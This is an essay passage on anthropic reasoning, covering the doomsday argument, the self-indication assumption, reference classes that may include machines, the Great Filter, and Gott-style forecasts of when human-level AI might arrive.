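Leslie's doubt that computers would ever be conscious suggests a different criterion, which is consciousness. You are wondering which observer you are, and you could not have turned out to be something with no experiences. On this view, a machine belongs in the reference class if and only if it is conscious, whatever it can do or looks like.

This partly answers Neal, since whether a machine is conscious seems to be a matter of fact and not an ethical choice. But it leads to a strange result. Suppose that you give even odds to machines being able to be conscious, and that only conscious machines count. It would be a mistake to average the earlier figures of 25 and 98 per cent, because your birth rank is now also evidence about consciousness. Instead, you split the 15 per cent for succession into two halves:

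7.5 ÷ 1 = 7.5 for succession by unconscious machines

7.5 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 0.0075 for succession by conscious machines

Extinction still contributes 5 and the long human future 0.08. The probability of extinction is then about 40 per cent and the probability of succession about 60 per cent, nearly all of it succession by unconscious machines. Your confidence that machines can be conscious falls from 50 per cent to about 20 per cent, even though you have no new evidence about machines.

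Neal describes a similar case with aliens. Suppose you expect at most 10^12 humans ever to live. You also think there may be intelligent beings on Jupiter, and that if there are, there will be 10^16 of them. If they belong to your reference class, finding that you are human lowers the odds that they exist by a factor of 10,000, even though nobody has looked at Jupiter. A determined defender of self-sampling could accept both results, since neither is contradictory. But anyone who finds them incredible has a reason to doubt the method, and making consciousness the criterion for the reference class doesn't remove that reason.

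The method may not need observers at all. Burock's *Antropocentric Bias* argues that the same kind of reasoning applies to inanimate objects. In Leslie's emerald experiment, each recipient concludes that they have a 5,000 in 5,003 chance of being in the larger group, and one could do the same calculation for a random emerald. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* raises the more basic question of what an observer is.

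Hanson wanted to include non-observers in the reference class. Bostrom objected in 1998 that if you could equally well have been a grain of sand, it would be extremely surprising to find yourself an observer. It would also be unclear what to count, since the bacteria in your body might be separate members or parts of you. He concluded that the class had to exclude non-observers, but he was unsure about posthumans, the greatly altered beings that people might become. He called the question of what to include "perhaps the biggest remaining philosophical problem in anthropic reasoning".

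### Machines that can join the discussion

Neal's argument about any two types of observer applies to machines we could talk to. Two people who share all their information and reason correctly should agree about the facts. Suppose there are 100 humans and either 100 or 10,000 machines. As many as possible form human-machine pairs and compare opinions.

A human with a partner was certain to have one whether there were 100 machines or 10,000, so she learns nothing about the number of machines from having one. Her machine partner was certain to be in a pair if there were 100 machines, but had a one in a hundred chance if there were 10,000. If each uses a reference class containing only its own type, the machine favours the smaller number by 100 to 1 and the human favours neither, even though they have shared everything they know.

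The human and the machine agree if they both use a reference class that includes humans and machines. The human reasons that she had one chance in two of being human if there were 100 machines, but only one in 101 if there were 10,000. That favours the smaller number of machines by about 50 to 1. The machine gets the same ratio if it considers both its chance of being a machine and its chance of having a partner.

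So anyone who uses self-sampling has a good reason to count machines they could discuss the question with. Neal points out that this makes the choice of reference class less arbitrary but also harder, because you would need to know everyone you ought to agree with. The argument also assumes that both parties to the discussion have opinions, so it can't show that a machine that prints odds believes them.

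A related criterion is the ability to consider the doomsday argument. Turchin, in *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, written in 2018, says that he can't be a random sample from all animals, because other animals can't think about such things. He prefers a class of people who could follow the argument, or one of people already thinking about it. To see how much the choice matters, he applies Gott's method to several classes. There is one chance in twenty that less than a twentieth of a class has gone by, so with 95 per cent confidence the remainder is no more than 19 times the past:

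| Reference class | Past so far | Most that remains, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, in years | 200,000 years | About 4 million years |
| Civilisation, in years | 5,000 years | About 100,000 years |
| Humans, by number | 60 billion | About 9,000 years |
| People able to understand the argument, by number | About a million | About 1,000 years |
| People who know the argument, by number | At least 10,000 | About 360 years |

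The longest of these limits is about 11,000 times the shortest. They are compatible, because people could forget the doomsday argument in the 24th century and live on for another million years. But they would conflict if people were bound to keep discussing the argument for as long as they existed, as in Bostrom's example of Crick and Watson.

Counting only people who know the argument seems too narrow. Korb and Oliver used such a reference class for moments of an individual life, and Bostrom said that it might not be the most plausible choice and that they hadn't tried to justify it. Turchin thinks the class may undermine itself, because people living much later would not be surprised at being early and so would not belong to it.

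The broader class consists of those able to consider the doomsday argument, so it would probably include machines. Language models already discuss the argument. If that counts as considering it, machines have belonged to the class for some years. If not, they presumably lack something, such as understanding or consciousness, and membership depends on more than an ability that can be tested.

### Thoughts instead of thinkers

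Bostrom's own solution, in the *Observation Selection Theory* chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, replaces observers with observer-moments, or short stretches of an observer's life. Under the strong self-sampling assumption, you treat your present observer-moment as a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. Suppose the only person who ever exists spends two hours in one room and then an hour in another, with amnesia so severe that he never knows how long he has been there. At any moment, he should give a probability of two thirds to being in the first room.

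If machines counted as observers, faster ones would count for more. The chapter suggests dividing lives into observer-moments by amount of experience rather than by clock time, so a mind on a faster computer would have more of them per second. A copied brain running a million times faster than the original, as Drexler imagined, would have 100 million years of experience in a century. In that century, 20,000 such minds could match the roughly 2 trillion years that all humans so far have lived. A footnote considers giving extra weight to clearer or more intense moments, and Pereira later used a similar weighting in an argument against superintelligence.

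Bostrom also uses observer-moments to avoid the doomsday conclusion. He returns to the incubator, which creates one black-bearded man if a coin lands tails, or one black-bearded man and one white-bearded man if it lands heads. This time everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light. If each hour is one observer-moment, tails produces two, and the man knows his beard is black in one of them. Heads produces four, and a man knows this in only one. If all the moments are in the same class, the man who sees a black beard should lower the probability of heads from one half to one third.

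Bostrom suggests putting that moment in a class of its own, since the man now has information that the others lack. A moment of seeing a black beard is then the only member of its class however the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at one half. Similarly, you know that you live before any machine takeover, and a machine living a million years after it will know that it does not. If this puts you in different classes, the number of machines makes no difference to you. But the people of a long human future would also be in a different class from you, so the three priors would not change.

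Such narrow classes have a cost. In a large enough universe, somebody will get a misleading result from almost any experiment. Suppose your class contains only observers with exactly your memories. All of them remember the same result, whether it is true or misleading, so remembering it tells you nothing about which it is. Neal notes that self-sampling needs a class at least slightly larger than this. (He himself goes on to replace self-sampling with a rule that needs no reference class.)

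Bostrom argues that you can't leave out observers whose states you can't distinguish from your own, because you might be one of them. This would cover the simulated people in Moravec's replays of history, if they have experiences and believe they are living in our century. It wouldn't settle whether to count a machine that knows it is a machine.

Between these limits, Bostrom accepts that the choice of reference class is partly subjective, and even that one person may use different classes at different times. In the next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he suggests that an application of his theory is generally more rigorous the less it depends on a particular definition of the class. The doomsday argument does badly by that standard, since the probability of extinction it gives ranges from 5 to 98 per cent depending on the definition.

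### What comes to an end

According to Turchin, each version of the doomsday argument predicts the end of its own reference class rather than the end of the world. If the class is human births, the argument predicts that human births will end, which could happen because cyborgs replace humans or because all humans merge into one superintelligent mind. Turchin still thinks catastrophe is the most likely explanation, but he bases this on a separate argument about why we see no alien civilisations.

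Bostrom says much the same about posthumans. If they belong to a different reference class from humans, the doomsday argument shows only that the change to posthumans will probably happen before the number of humans who have ever lived grows vastly beyond today's total.

Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, models this possibility with an urn. Red balls stand for our subspecies, *Homo sapiens sapiens*, and green balls for a more advanced one that evolves from it. Any green balls go into the urn only after you have drawn, so you couldn't have drawn one, and drawing a low-numbered red ball is no evidence against them. The red balls might all be there from the start, in which case the usual doomsday reasoning applies to them, or some might also arrive later.

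Paul Franceschi sees no objective way to choose between these two accounts of the red balls, so he gives each a probability of one half. He also gives a probability of one half to green balls arriving, which produces four cases with a probability of one quarter each. Our subspecies dies out soon and leaves no successors in only one of them. He concludes that this frightening outcome has a probability of no more than one quarter and that the other three cases are reassuring.

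Franceschi's 25 per cent matches the figure in the example of three futures only by coincidence. The example's figure came from priors for particular futures, while Franceschi's comes from dividing the possibilities into four and treating them as equally likely. Someone who combined the two cases in which our subspecies survives would have three possibilities and could just as well conclude one third. Franceschi also treats early extinction as certain whenever the usual doomsday reasoning applies, but that reasoning only raises its probability.

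His most useful suggestion is that the number of humans might already be settled while the number of successors is still open. If so, we could count successors as members of the class without making extinction more likely. But he gives no reason to expect this difference. How many humans will live and how many machines they will build both depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. He also imagines the successors as an advanced kind of human, so he can reasonably call their arrival reassuring. If they were machines and Leslie's doubt about consciousness was justified, their arrival would be no better than extinction.

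## Does our existence favour a populous future instead?

The doomsday argument uses your birth rank as evidence about the future, but not your existence. Some of its critics think your existence is evidence too. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. If one future would contain 1,000 times as many people as another, your existence multiplies the odds in its favour by 1,000.

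For a future containing N people in all, SIA therefore multiplies the prior by N. The self-sampling assumption, by which you reason as a random member of your reference class, then multiplies it by the chance of having your particular birth rank, which is 1/N:

prior × N × 1/N = prior

In Bostrom's example, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion, with a prior probability of 5 per cent, or 200 trillion. SIA changes the odds from 5 to 95 to 5 to 95,000, so the probability of the smaller total falls to about 0.005 per cent. Taking your birth rank into account then multiplies the odds on the smaller total by 1,000, which returns its probability to 5 per cent.

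The choice of reference class also stops mattering, because each future's probability is now both multiplied and divided by the size of the class. Neal shows that this holds for any class broad enough to include everyone who could have observed what you have observed. In the example of three futures, extinction without successors had a probability of 25 or 98 per cent, depending on whether machines counted. With SIA it keeps its prior of 5 per cent either way. Your birth rank also stops being evidence that machines can't be conscious.

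If this is right, only the ordinary evidence should determine our estimate of the risk from thinking machines. Someone who gives machines a 10 per cent chance of wiping us out this century should stay at 10 per cent, however many people might otherwise have lived. A new forecast can still change her estimate, for instance if it implies less time to make the machines safe, but she should not then increase the result because of her birth rank.

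### From Dieks to Olum

Several people seem to have thought of this objection independently. The *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, an annotated bibliography, names the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks as probably the first, in 1992. Kopf, Krtouš and Page worked out the cancellation in 1994, and Bartha and Hitchcock defended it in 1999. Bostrom coined the name "self-indication assumption" but rejects the assumption itself.

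Dieks (2005) later argued, in *Reasoning About the Future*, that the cancellation doesn't require SIA as an extra assumption, because our ordinary estimates of the risk of extinction already reflect our place in history. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent does so knowing what century it is. If she forgot the date, she would have to allow that she might be living at any time in a very long history, and the long future would become more probable. Learning the date again would bring her estimate back to 5 per cent.

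The dispute is therefore about what a person who has forgotten the date should believe. In Leslie's amnesia case, she keeps her 5 per cent estimate until she learns her birth rank, then raises it. Dieks thinks 5 per cent is the estimate of someone who already knows the date. His account fits the way people estimate these risks, since nobody assesses the danger of nuclear war without knowing whether nuclear weapons exist.

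In the published version, *Reasoning about the future*, Dieks (2007) connects this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. A sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. The problem is how probable she should consider heads when she wakes. "Halfers" answer one half because the coin is fair. "Thirders" answer one third because, over many repetitions, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Dieks argues that thirders must reject the doomsday argument and that halfers should believe doom is imminent, though he thinks halfers are wrong.

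Olum gave the fullest defence of SIA. He uses a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Self-sampling alone puts the probability of heads at 99 per cent. Olum says it is one half, since there are ten ways for you to be in those rooms if the coin landed heads and ten if it landed tails.

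He then describes two versions whose answers everyone should agree on. In one, an experimenter picks her ten or 1,000 subjects at random from a huge pool that includes you. Being picked is strong evidence for the larger group, and finding yourself in the first ten rooms cancels that evidence. In the other, she makes sure to include you however the coin lands. Being picked is then no evidence of the group's size, and your low room number makes heads 99 per cent probable. The question is which version is more like being born.

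Olum chooses the random version because it treats everybody alike. If the experimenter guarantees places to you and nine others, at least 990 people in the larger group have no guarantee and can't reason as you do. To apply the guaranteed version to the real world, you would have to think that you were bound to exist and that most other people were not.

Leslie objected that SIA treats us as if we had been immaterial souls hoping for bodies, each more likely to get one the more bodies there were. This objection applies to the pool, whose members exist before anyone picks them. But in the guaranteed version you also exist before the coin lands, so it is no better as a model of birth.

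Some of Olum's other arguments don't use a pool. Suppose a coin toss produces ten billion people on tails and a smaller number, which you know, on heads. Under self-sampling alone, your existence leaves the probability of heads at one half whether that smaller number is a billion, a thousand or one. If the number is zero, the probability drops abruptly to zero, because you exist. Under SIA, the probability falls smoothly towards zero as the number gets smaller.

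Olum also points out that the doomsday argument makes the risk of disaster depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. If every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, then both the short and the long human histories exist, and even the argument's defenders agree that it doesn't apply. It seems odd that an asteroid would be less likely to hit us under one interpretation than under another.

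Olum's strangest case concerns a star with a 90 per cent chance of exploding. The explosion would do great damage on Earth but not kill everyone. Suppose we make a firm plan to colonise space if the star explodes and not otherwise. An explosion would then put us among the first tiny fraction of all humans, so doomsday reasoning implies that it is unlikely. Making the plan would therefore seem to protect us, even if the star had already exploded and its light had not yet reached us. Bostrom accepts that the doomsday argument leads to results like this but thinks they are less bad than they seem. Olum finds it easier to give up the reasoning that produces them.

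A similar cancellation occurs in Gott's formula, where it is much less controversial. Gott divides the probability of each possible lifetime by that lifetime. Bostrom objects that finding the Berlin Wall standing is evidence of a long life, so one should also multiply by the lifetime, which cancels the division. Olum gives the example of a radioactive nucleus found in a laboratory. Its age is no evidence about how much longer it will last, but Gott's method would wrongly make a short remaining life more probable.

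Olum also checked the formula against Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Gott's method gives a show that has run for four days a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within another 156 days, but only about 78 per cent did. The method did better for long-running shows, because Gott's assumption about lifetimes and his omission of the extra factor partly offset each other. This supports the cancellation for shows and nuclei, which exist whether or not you observe them, but it doesn't show that the cancellation also applies to your own existence.

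### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two. One implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physical evidence favours neither theory, and the physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more probable.

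Most people think the philosopher has made a mistake. She cannot use her birth rank to cancel SIA, as we can in the doomsday argument, because she does not know her rank among all observers in the universe.

Olum thinks the philosopher is right, provided that the theories were about equally credible before anyone considered the number of observers. He compares the case with a single agreed theory on which there are many universes, some a trillion times larger than others. It would not seem presumptuous to assume that you live in one of the large ones. But on that theory all the universes exist, while at most one of the two rival theories is true. The two sides disagree about whether merely possible people should count in the same way as actual people.

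Olum also suggests a way to avoid the philosopher's conclusion. Suppose a stranger offers to pay you $10 tomorrow if you give him $1 today. You refuse, and you would still refuse if he promised $10 million. So your probability that he will pay must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Perhaps the prior for a theory of the universe should likewise shrink in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. The smaller prior would then cancel the effect of the larger number of observers, and the physicists should run their experiment.

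This second answer could bring back the doomsday argument. If one also reduced the prior of a long human future in proportion to its population, the calculation would become:

prior × 1/N × N × 1/N = prior × 1/N

SIA was supposed to prevent that result. Olum would have to restrict the reduction to basic theories about the universe and exempt the number of future humans, which depends on wars, birth rates and inventions within it. This has some justification, because we have ordinary evidence about those things and don't need a general rule about large numbers, but the restriction still needs its own defence.

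In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković replied that Olum's defence of SIA fails. They think the doomsday argument is inconclusive, so one can reject both it and SIA. In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom bases this position on the freedom he allows in choosing a reference class. On this view, two people could accept the same forecast of dangerous machines but disagree about whether their birth rank should raise their estimate of the risk, without either being irrational.

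In his 2022 doctoral thesis, Joe Carlsmith defended SIA by showing that self-sampling alone can be just as presumptuous. Suppose both theories in Bostrom's story place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The number of people at the centre is the same on either theory, so someone who combines SIA with self-sampling has no preference between them. Someone who uses self-sampling alone reasons that she was a trillion times less likely to find herself at the centre of the larger universe, so she bets a trillion to one on the smaller without running an experiment. Bostrom's story is therefore a poor reason to prefer self-sampling on its own, although this doesn't make the original philosopher's confidence any more believable.

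Another reply, which Monton made in 2003 and Mogensen develops, is that the philosopher has overlooked some of her evidence. She knows that she is here now and that nobody else occupies this spot. If somebody is here on both theories, self-sampling makes her a trillion times less likely to be that person in the larger universe, which cancels the boost SIA gives that universe. Bradley's *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* (2005) rejected Monton's version. According to Mogensen, Bradley argued that anyone who knows her place is occupied on both hypotheses also knows the relevant facts about her birth rank.

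### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal thought both assumptions were ad hoc and wanted to keep the cancellation without them. His alternative is full non-indexical conditioning, in which you update on the fact that someone with all your knowledge and memories exists, but not on the "indexical" information that this person is you.

Neal illustrates the method with an experiment. You are one of an unknown number of subjects, with every number from 1 to 20 equally likely beforehand. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you considered only that some subject got that sequence, 20 subjects would become about seven times as probable as one. But you also have many other memories, and someone with all of them is 20 times as likely to be among 20 subjects as to be the only subject. He considers 20 the right ratio, because you were 20 times as likely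 to be recruited.

The method leaves the prior unchanged when applied to the doomsday argument. You remember growing up in a world of about eight billion people, with no settled galaxy. Somebody with those memories is equally likely to exist whether humanity dies out in 2100 or lasts for a million years, because anyone born in the far future will have different memories. The same applies to a machine that remembers starting work in 2090. So your memories are evidence about the future only in the ordinary way, through what you have learned about weapons, diseases and computers.

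Moravec's replays of history would be an exception. If machines simulated our century in enough detail, they might create many more people with memories like yours, and your memories would then be evidence for a future with such machines. Neal restricts his method to universes that are unlikely to contain two observers with exactly the same memories, so it would have to be extended to handle this case.

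Neal distinguishes two versions of the presumptuous philosopher. In one, the competing theories agree on the size of the universe but disagree about how densely observers occur in it. He accepts that the theory with more observers becomes more probable, because a species with someone like you in it is more likely to appear if there are more intelligent species. In the other, the theories disagree about the size of the universe. He doesn't think anything clear follows from this version, so he doesn't count the story as a refutation. He also warns that pushing thought experiments to extremes has produced false paradoxes elsewhere.

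The main attraction of Neal's method is that it needs no reference class. But it leaves out one thing you seem to know, which is that the memories are yours. Neal argues that this makes no difference in ordinary cases.

### Nobody drew us from all of time

Another objection is that the doomsday argument treats you as a random sample even though no sampling took place. William Eckhardt raised it in the 1990s, and George Sowers and Elliott Sober later made similar criticisms. Your birth rank depends on when you were born, so anyone born around now must have a rank of roughly 117 billion and could not have had one of 50 trillion.

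Sowers compares this with counting balls. An urn holds either ten balls or a million, and you take them out one at a time. Your boss comes in when you have counted seven and asks how many there are. You can say only that there are at least seven. If the time your boss comes in doesn't depend on the number of balls, you were as likely to be interrupted at seven with ten balls in the urn as with a million.

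Bostrom replied that the doomsday argument doesn't require a physical lottery, or what he calls a "time-traveling quantum stork". The self-sampling assumption is a rule about how strongly you should believe something. For example, if you know that 30 per cent of people carry a certain undetectable stretch of DNA, you should give yourself a 30 per cent chance of carrying it, even though nobody picked you at random from the population.

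He also argues that it doesn't matter whether the observers live at the same time. In one version of his dungeon, a machine creates either ten or a hundred people at once, each in a numbered cell. In another, it creates one person a day and kills each before making the next. A person in the second version can be in cell 7 only on the seventh day, but someone who doesn't know the date can't use that fact, so she should reason about her cell number just as she would if everyone were alive together.

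According to Bostrom, Sowers also made a logical mistake when he treated "my rank is n" as equivalent to "at least n people will exist". For example, at least one person has existed, but that doesn't mean your rank is 1.

These replies answer the complaint that there was no lottery, but not the urn example, because the number of balls you have counted is evidence only if it was more likely with one urn than with the other. Bostrom gets a doomsday shift by assuming that you were equally likely to stop at any number up to the total. We have no reason to assume this in Sowers's story, where the boss comes back when he likes. *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (2007), a reply to Sowers, reduces his thought experiment to a probability model and finds that Dieks had already used the same model.

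Greenberg objected that your position among humans can't be random if your chance of being born didn't depend on how many humans there would be. *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument* interprets this to mean that anyone who accepts self-sampling must also accept SIA. So the random-sample objection is hard to separate from the dispute about SIA. If the objection succeeds, it too leaves the ordinary estimate of the risk from machines unchanged.

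Sober's objection is more clearly independent. He sees no process for Leslie's urn to represent, because nothing has a tendency to assign people to dates. He accepts urns as models of real chance processes. For example, if one driver has twenty accidents and another has none, an urn can represent their different tendencies to crash. The DNA example is a fair answer to Sober, since nothing need have assigned you to your genes at random either.

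Sober also tried to test Leslie's assumption. He had joined a society of coin collectors as a child and the American Philosophical Association as an adult. He argued that if Leslie is right, then among surviving organisations of the same age, those a person joined earlier should tend to close earlier, but there is surely no such tendency.

However, Leslie's assumption doesn't seem to predict one. Suppose two clubs have each had 1,000 members so far, and you were the 10th member of one and the 900th of the other. Either rank has a probability of one in 2,000 if the club will have 2,000 members in all, and one in 10,000 if it will have 10,000. The evidence favours the smaller total by five to one for both clubs, so your ranks give no reason to expect one club to close before the other. Sober's tests of Gott's formula are more damaging. He doubts, for instance, its implication that one in forty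 repressive regimes that reach the age of 50 will last another 1,950 years.

### Importance instead of birth rank

Mogensen agrees that the original doomsday argument fails but thinks a related one does not. The related argument starts from the premise that you are unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live.

He defines your importance as the largest change, for better or worse, that you would expect any action open to you to make to the total value of human history. The action counts even if you never take it. Carl Sagan called the present era a "time of perils", in which humanity can destroy itself but hasn't yet spread to other planets. If he was right, and the danger will be far lower afterwards, people alive now could affect whether trillions of others ever exist, and nobody later would have as much influence.

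Mogensen supposes that there will be either 100 billion humans in all, with a prior probability of 5 per cent, or 100 trillion. In both cases, the most important people are the ten billion who live through the time of perils. They are one in ten of all humans if the total is small and one in 10,000 if it is large. Under self-sampling, you are therefore 1,000 times more likely to find yourself among them if the total is small, and learning that you are one of them raises the probability of the small total from 5 to about 98 per cent.

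Mogensen doesn't think SIA can cancel this shift. In his view, SIA has already cancelled the effect of knowing that you are here now. That knowledge implies that you were born before anyone who exists only in the long future, so learning your birth rank adds nothing, and the original doomsday argument fails. But knowing that you are here now doesn't tell you how important you are. Your importance is therefore further evidence, and he says that using SIA against it would count SIA twice.

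His own figures seem to undermine this step. Suppose you already know that you are among the first 100 billion people, who will have existed on either hypothesis. Ten billion of them live through the time of perils, so your chance of being one of those is one in ten whether the total is small or large. Finding that you are important therefore favours neither hypothesis. Considering everything at once gives the same answer. If N people ever live, the chance that a random one of them lives through the time of perils is 10 billion ÷ N, and SIA multiplies this by N. This cancels the only factor of 1/N, so there is no need to use SIA twice.

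Even if Mogensen's argument works, we can avoid its conclusion if we have much less influence than we think. He considers the possibility that the effects of anything we do get lost in "complex networks and sluggish institutions", leaving us as helpless as dinosaurs watching the asteroid arrive. We would then not be unusually important, and our position would not be surprising in a long history. Mogensen is unsure which conclusion to accept but leans towards the view that we have little influence.

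He finds it less helpful to suppose that the danger never falls. A constant 15 per cent risk of extinction each century would make us typical, but humanity would be more likely than not to die out within 450 years. Survival will become difficult again when the stars burn out in about 10^14 years, but that doesn't help either, because people living then would have far fewer future lives to save and so would be less important than we are.

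This argument is interesting largely because forecasts of thinking machines are one reason to believe that we live in a time of perils. Someone who expects such machines within decades and thinks people alive today can make them safe is claiming to be extraordinarily important. If Mogensen is right, she should either think extinction much more likely than the ordinary evidence suggests or doubt that she can do much about it. If SIA cancels the shift, she can keep both her forecast and her hope of influencing the outcome.

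### The silent sky

People who accept SIA may still have a reason for pessimism. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA, combined with the absence of visible aliens, leads to a different doomsday. The universe contains a huge number of planets, yet we see no sign that anyone has colonised the galaxy. Some obstacle, called the Great Filter, must usually prevent lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread between the stars. It may come early, if life or intelligence hardly ever evolves, or late, if civilisations like ours are common but nearly always fail before they colonise anything.

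Suppose, with invented figures, that a billion planets could support life:

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 1 | 1,000 |
| Civilisations that go on to colonise | 1 | 1 |

The sky would look equally empty whether the filter is early or late, but a late filter would leave 1,000 times as many civilisations at our stage. SIA and self-sampling together weight each hypothesis by the number of observers in your position, so the odds on a late filter rise a thousandfold. A prior probability of 1 per cent becomes about 91 per cent. With a late filter, a civilisation at our stage has one chance in 1,000 of colonising anything.

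Birth ranks cancelled out because as many people would have our ranks in a short future as in a long one. This argument has no such cancellation because the two hypotheses imply different numbers of civilisations like ours. The conclusion depends on the evidence about aliens and on the assumption that successful civilisations would spread visibly. Neal also draws a pessimistic conclusion from the absence of such civilisations, but he calls it milder than the doomsday argument's and attributes it to empirical evidence, not anthropic reasoning.

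Even if every civilisation builds machines that destroy it, this alone would not make artificial intelligence the late filter, because the machines would remain. They should be better at colonising space than their makers were, and Moravec expected them to spread at almost the speed of light. If half of the 1,000 civilisations in the example ended this way, there would be about 500 expanding populations of machines, but we are trying to explain why there is at most one. For a takeover to explain the silence, something must also stop the machines nearly every time. They might destroy themselves soon afterwards, or have goals that give them no reason to leave home.

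Very fast machines would be hard to see coming. Machines travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light from a million light years away would arrive only about 10,000 years after the first light from their departure. An empty sky is therefore weak evidence that no such machines are on their way. But none seem to have arrived here in the Earth's 4.5 billion years. SIA also counts against such machines being common, because they would then have overrun many planets before anyone like us could evolve.

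Grace's argument therefore does little to raise the probability of a takeover by machines that go on to spread. It fits disasters that leave nobody behind, such as an engineered plague. A late filter need not mean extinction, though, because travel between the stars may simply be too difficult for anyone. Some dangers from computers are also consistent with the silence. Leslie worried about computers that helped control nuclear weapons, and a war started by a computer error could destroy both a civilisation and its machines.

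## Can anthropic reasoning predict when the machines arrive?

Some people have adapted the doomsday argument to use our own position as evidence about thinking machines. They have used it to estimate when the machines will arrive, and to argue either that superintelligence will probably never exist or that it will exist but won't be conscious.

### Gott's formula and the age of AI research

Turchin applied Gott's formula to the search for human-level machine intelligence. The formula treats the present as a random moment in a thing's lifetime. He dated the search from the 1956 Dartmouth conference and used 2016, when he first wrote about the idea, as the random moment. The search was then sixty years old, so under the formula it had an even chance of ending within another sixty years, by 2076. He noted that a survey of researchers had produced a similar median date, 2062.

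The search is now seventy years old, which puts the median in 2096. The 95 per cent interval runs from one 39th of seventy years to 39 times seventy years, or from the middle of 2028 to about the year 4750. The chance that the search will end within the next x years is

x ÷ (70 + x)

The formula gives a 12.5 per cent chance that the search ends by 2036 and about a 26 per cent chance that it ends by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are somewhat more optimistic, and their answers imply about 40 per cent by 2050. But the formula covers any end to the search. Turchin points out that research might stop for reasons other than success, and extinction would be one of them.

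Ten years without success have moved the median date twenty years later, because each year adds one year to the age of the search and another to the expected wait. The formula also gives implausible forecasts early in the search. In the summer of 1957, when the search was a year old, it would have given an even chance of human-level machines by the summer of 1958. That is more optimistic than Herbert Simon, who was then predicting a computer chess champion within ten years.

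Tom Davidson addressed this problem in his *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, his model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The traditional way to estimate such a chance from a run of failures is Laplace's rule of succession, which Turchin describes as the same rule as Gott's. Davidson objects, in his summary for Open Philanthropy, that Laplace's rule gives the first trial an implausibly high 50 per cent chance of success. In his version, the forecaster has to choose the first trial's chance of success, the starting date and what counts as a trial.

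The forecast depends heavily on the chance given to the first year. Laplace's rule makes it one in two, which hardly anyone in 1956 would have accepted. After seventy failures, the rule gives a median wait of 71 years, or a date of 2096. Starting with a one in a hundred chance, and otherwise following Laplace, gives a median wait of 169 years.

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) makes the more basic objection that Gott's reasoning is correct only for something whose age you don't know. A dog chosen without regard to age has about an even chance of being in the first half of its life, because roughly half of all dogs are. It doesn't follow that a fourteen-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 28. Once you know the dog's age, you should go by how long dogs usually live.

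Caves chose six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying his rule applied to a random dog from the sample. By 2008 all six were dead. Caves had picked the oldest dogs on a list of 24, so this did not test the rule on random dogs. But the search for thinking machines isn't a random case either, since we know how old it is.

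Baseball offers a closer parallel to forecasting machine intelligence, because fans were also waiting for an event. In 1996 Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won the World Series since 1917. They won it in 2005. According to Caves, Gott's rule gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by then, while giving every team the same chance each year gave them 26 per cent. One win is weak evidence, but the better forecast used knowledge of baseball. Caves would use Gott's rule only where nobody can identify a relevant time scale. AI research has several, such as the time it takes to double computer speed or train a new model.

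### Counting researchers instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a randomly chosen researcher is likely to be a recent one. According to a comment on Davidson's report, if the number of observers is growing exponentially, the median observer lives just one doubling before the end.

Suppose the number of researchers doubles every five years. Ten researchers in 1956 would have become about 160,000 by now, so the figure isn't absurd, although real growth was much less regular. The total amount of research also doubles every five years, which means that the next five years will contain as much of it as the whole period since 1956. Gott's formula gives an even chance that the final total will be less than twice the present one, and a 97.5 per cent chance that it will be less than forty times the present one. So

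median wait = doubling time

upper limit = doubling time × log2(40) ≈ 5.3 × doubling time

With a doubling time of five years, the median is 2031 and the upper limit is 2053. The same formula, applied in the same month, can produce very different dates:

| What one counts | Median | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Years since Turing's paper of 1950 | 2102 | 2028 to about 4990 |
| Years since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 | 2096 | 2028 to about 4750 |
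| Years since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 | 2030 | 2026 to about 2180 |
| Research, if researchers double every ten years | 2036 | 2027 to 2080 |
| Research, if researchers double every five years | 2031 | 2026 to 2053 |

Moving the start from Turing's paper to the Dartmouth conference makes little difference. But if the serious attempt began with ChatGPT, the median is 66 years earlier than if it began at Dartmouth. One could also count the computer operations used for AI instead of years. If those doubled every year, the median would be October 2027.

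The short estimates also assume that growth continues. The research done so far equals about seven years' work at the current rate. If the number of researchers stayed at its present level, the median would be about 2034, but the upper limit would move from 2053 to about 2300.

The online essay *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* has a similar example about human births. Someone in 1965 who expected births to keep growing by 2 per cent a year would have put the median date of extinction at 2085. By 2005 growth had slowed, and the essay's median date for an estimate made that year was 2835.

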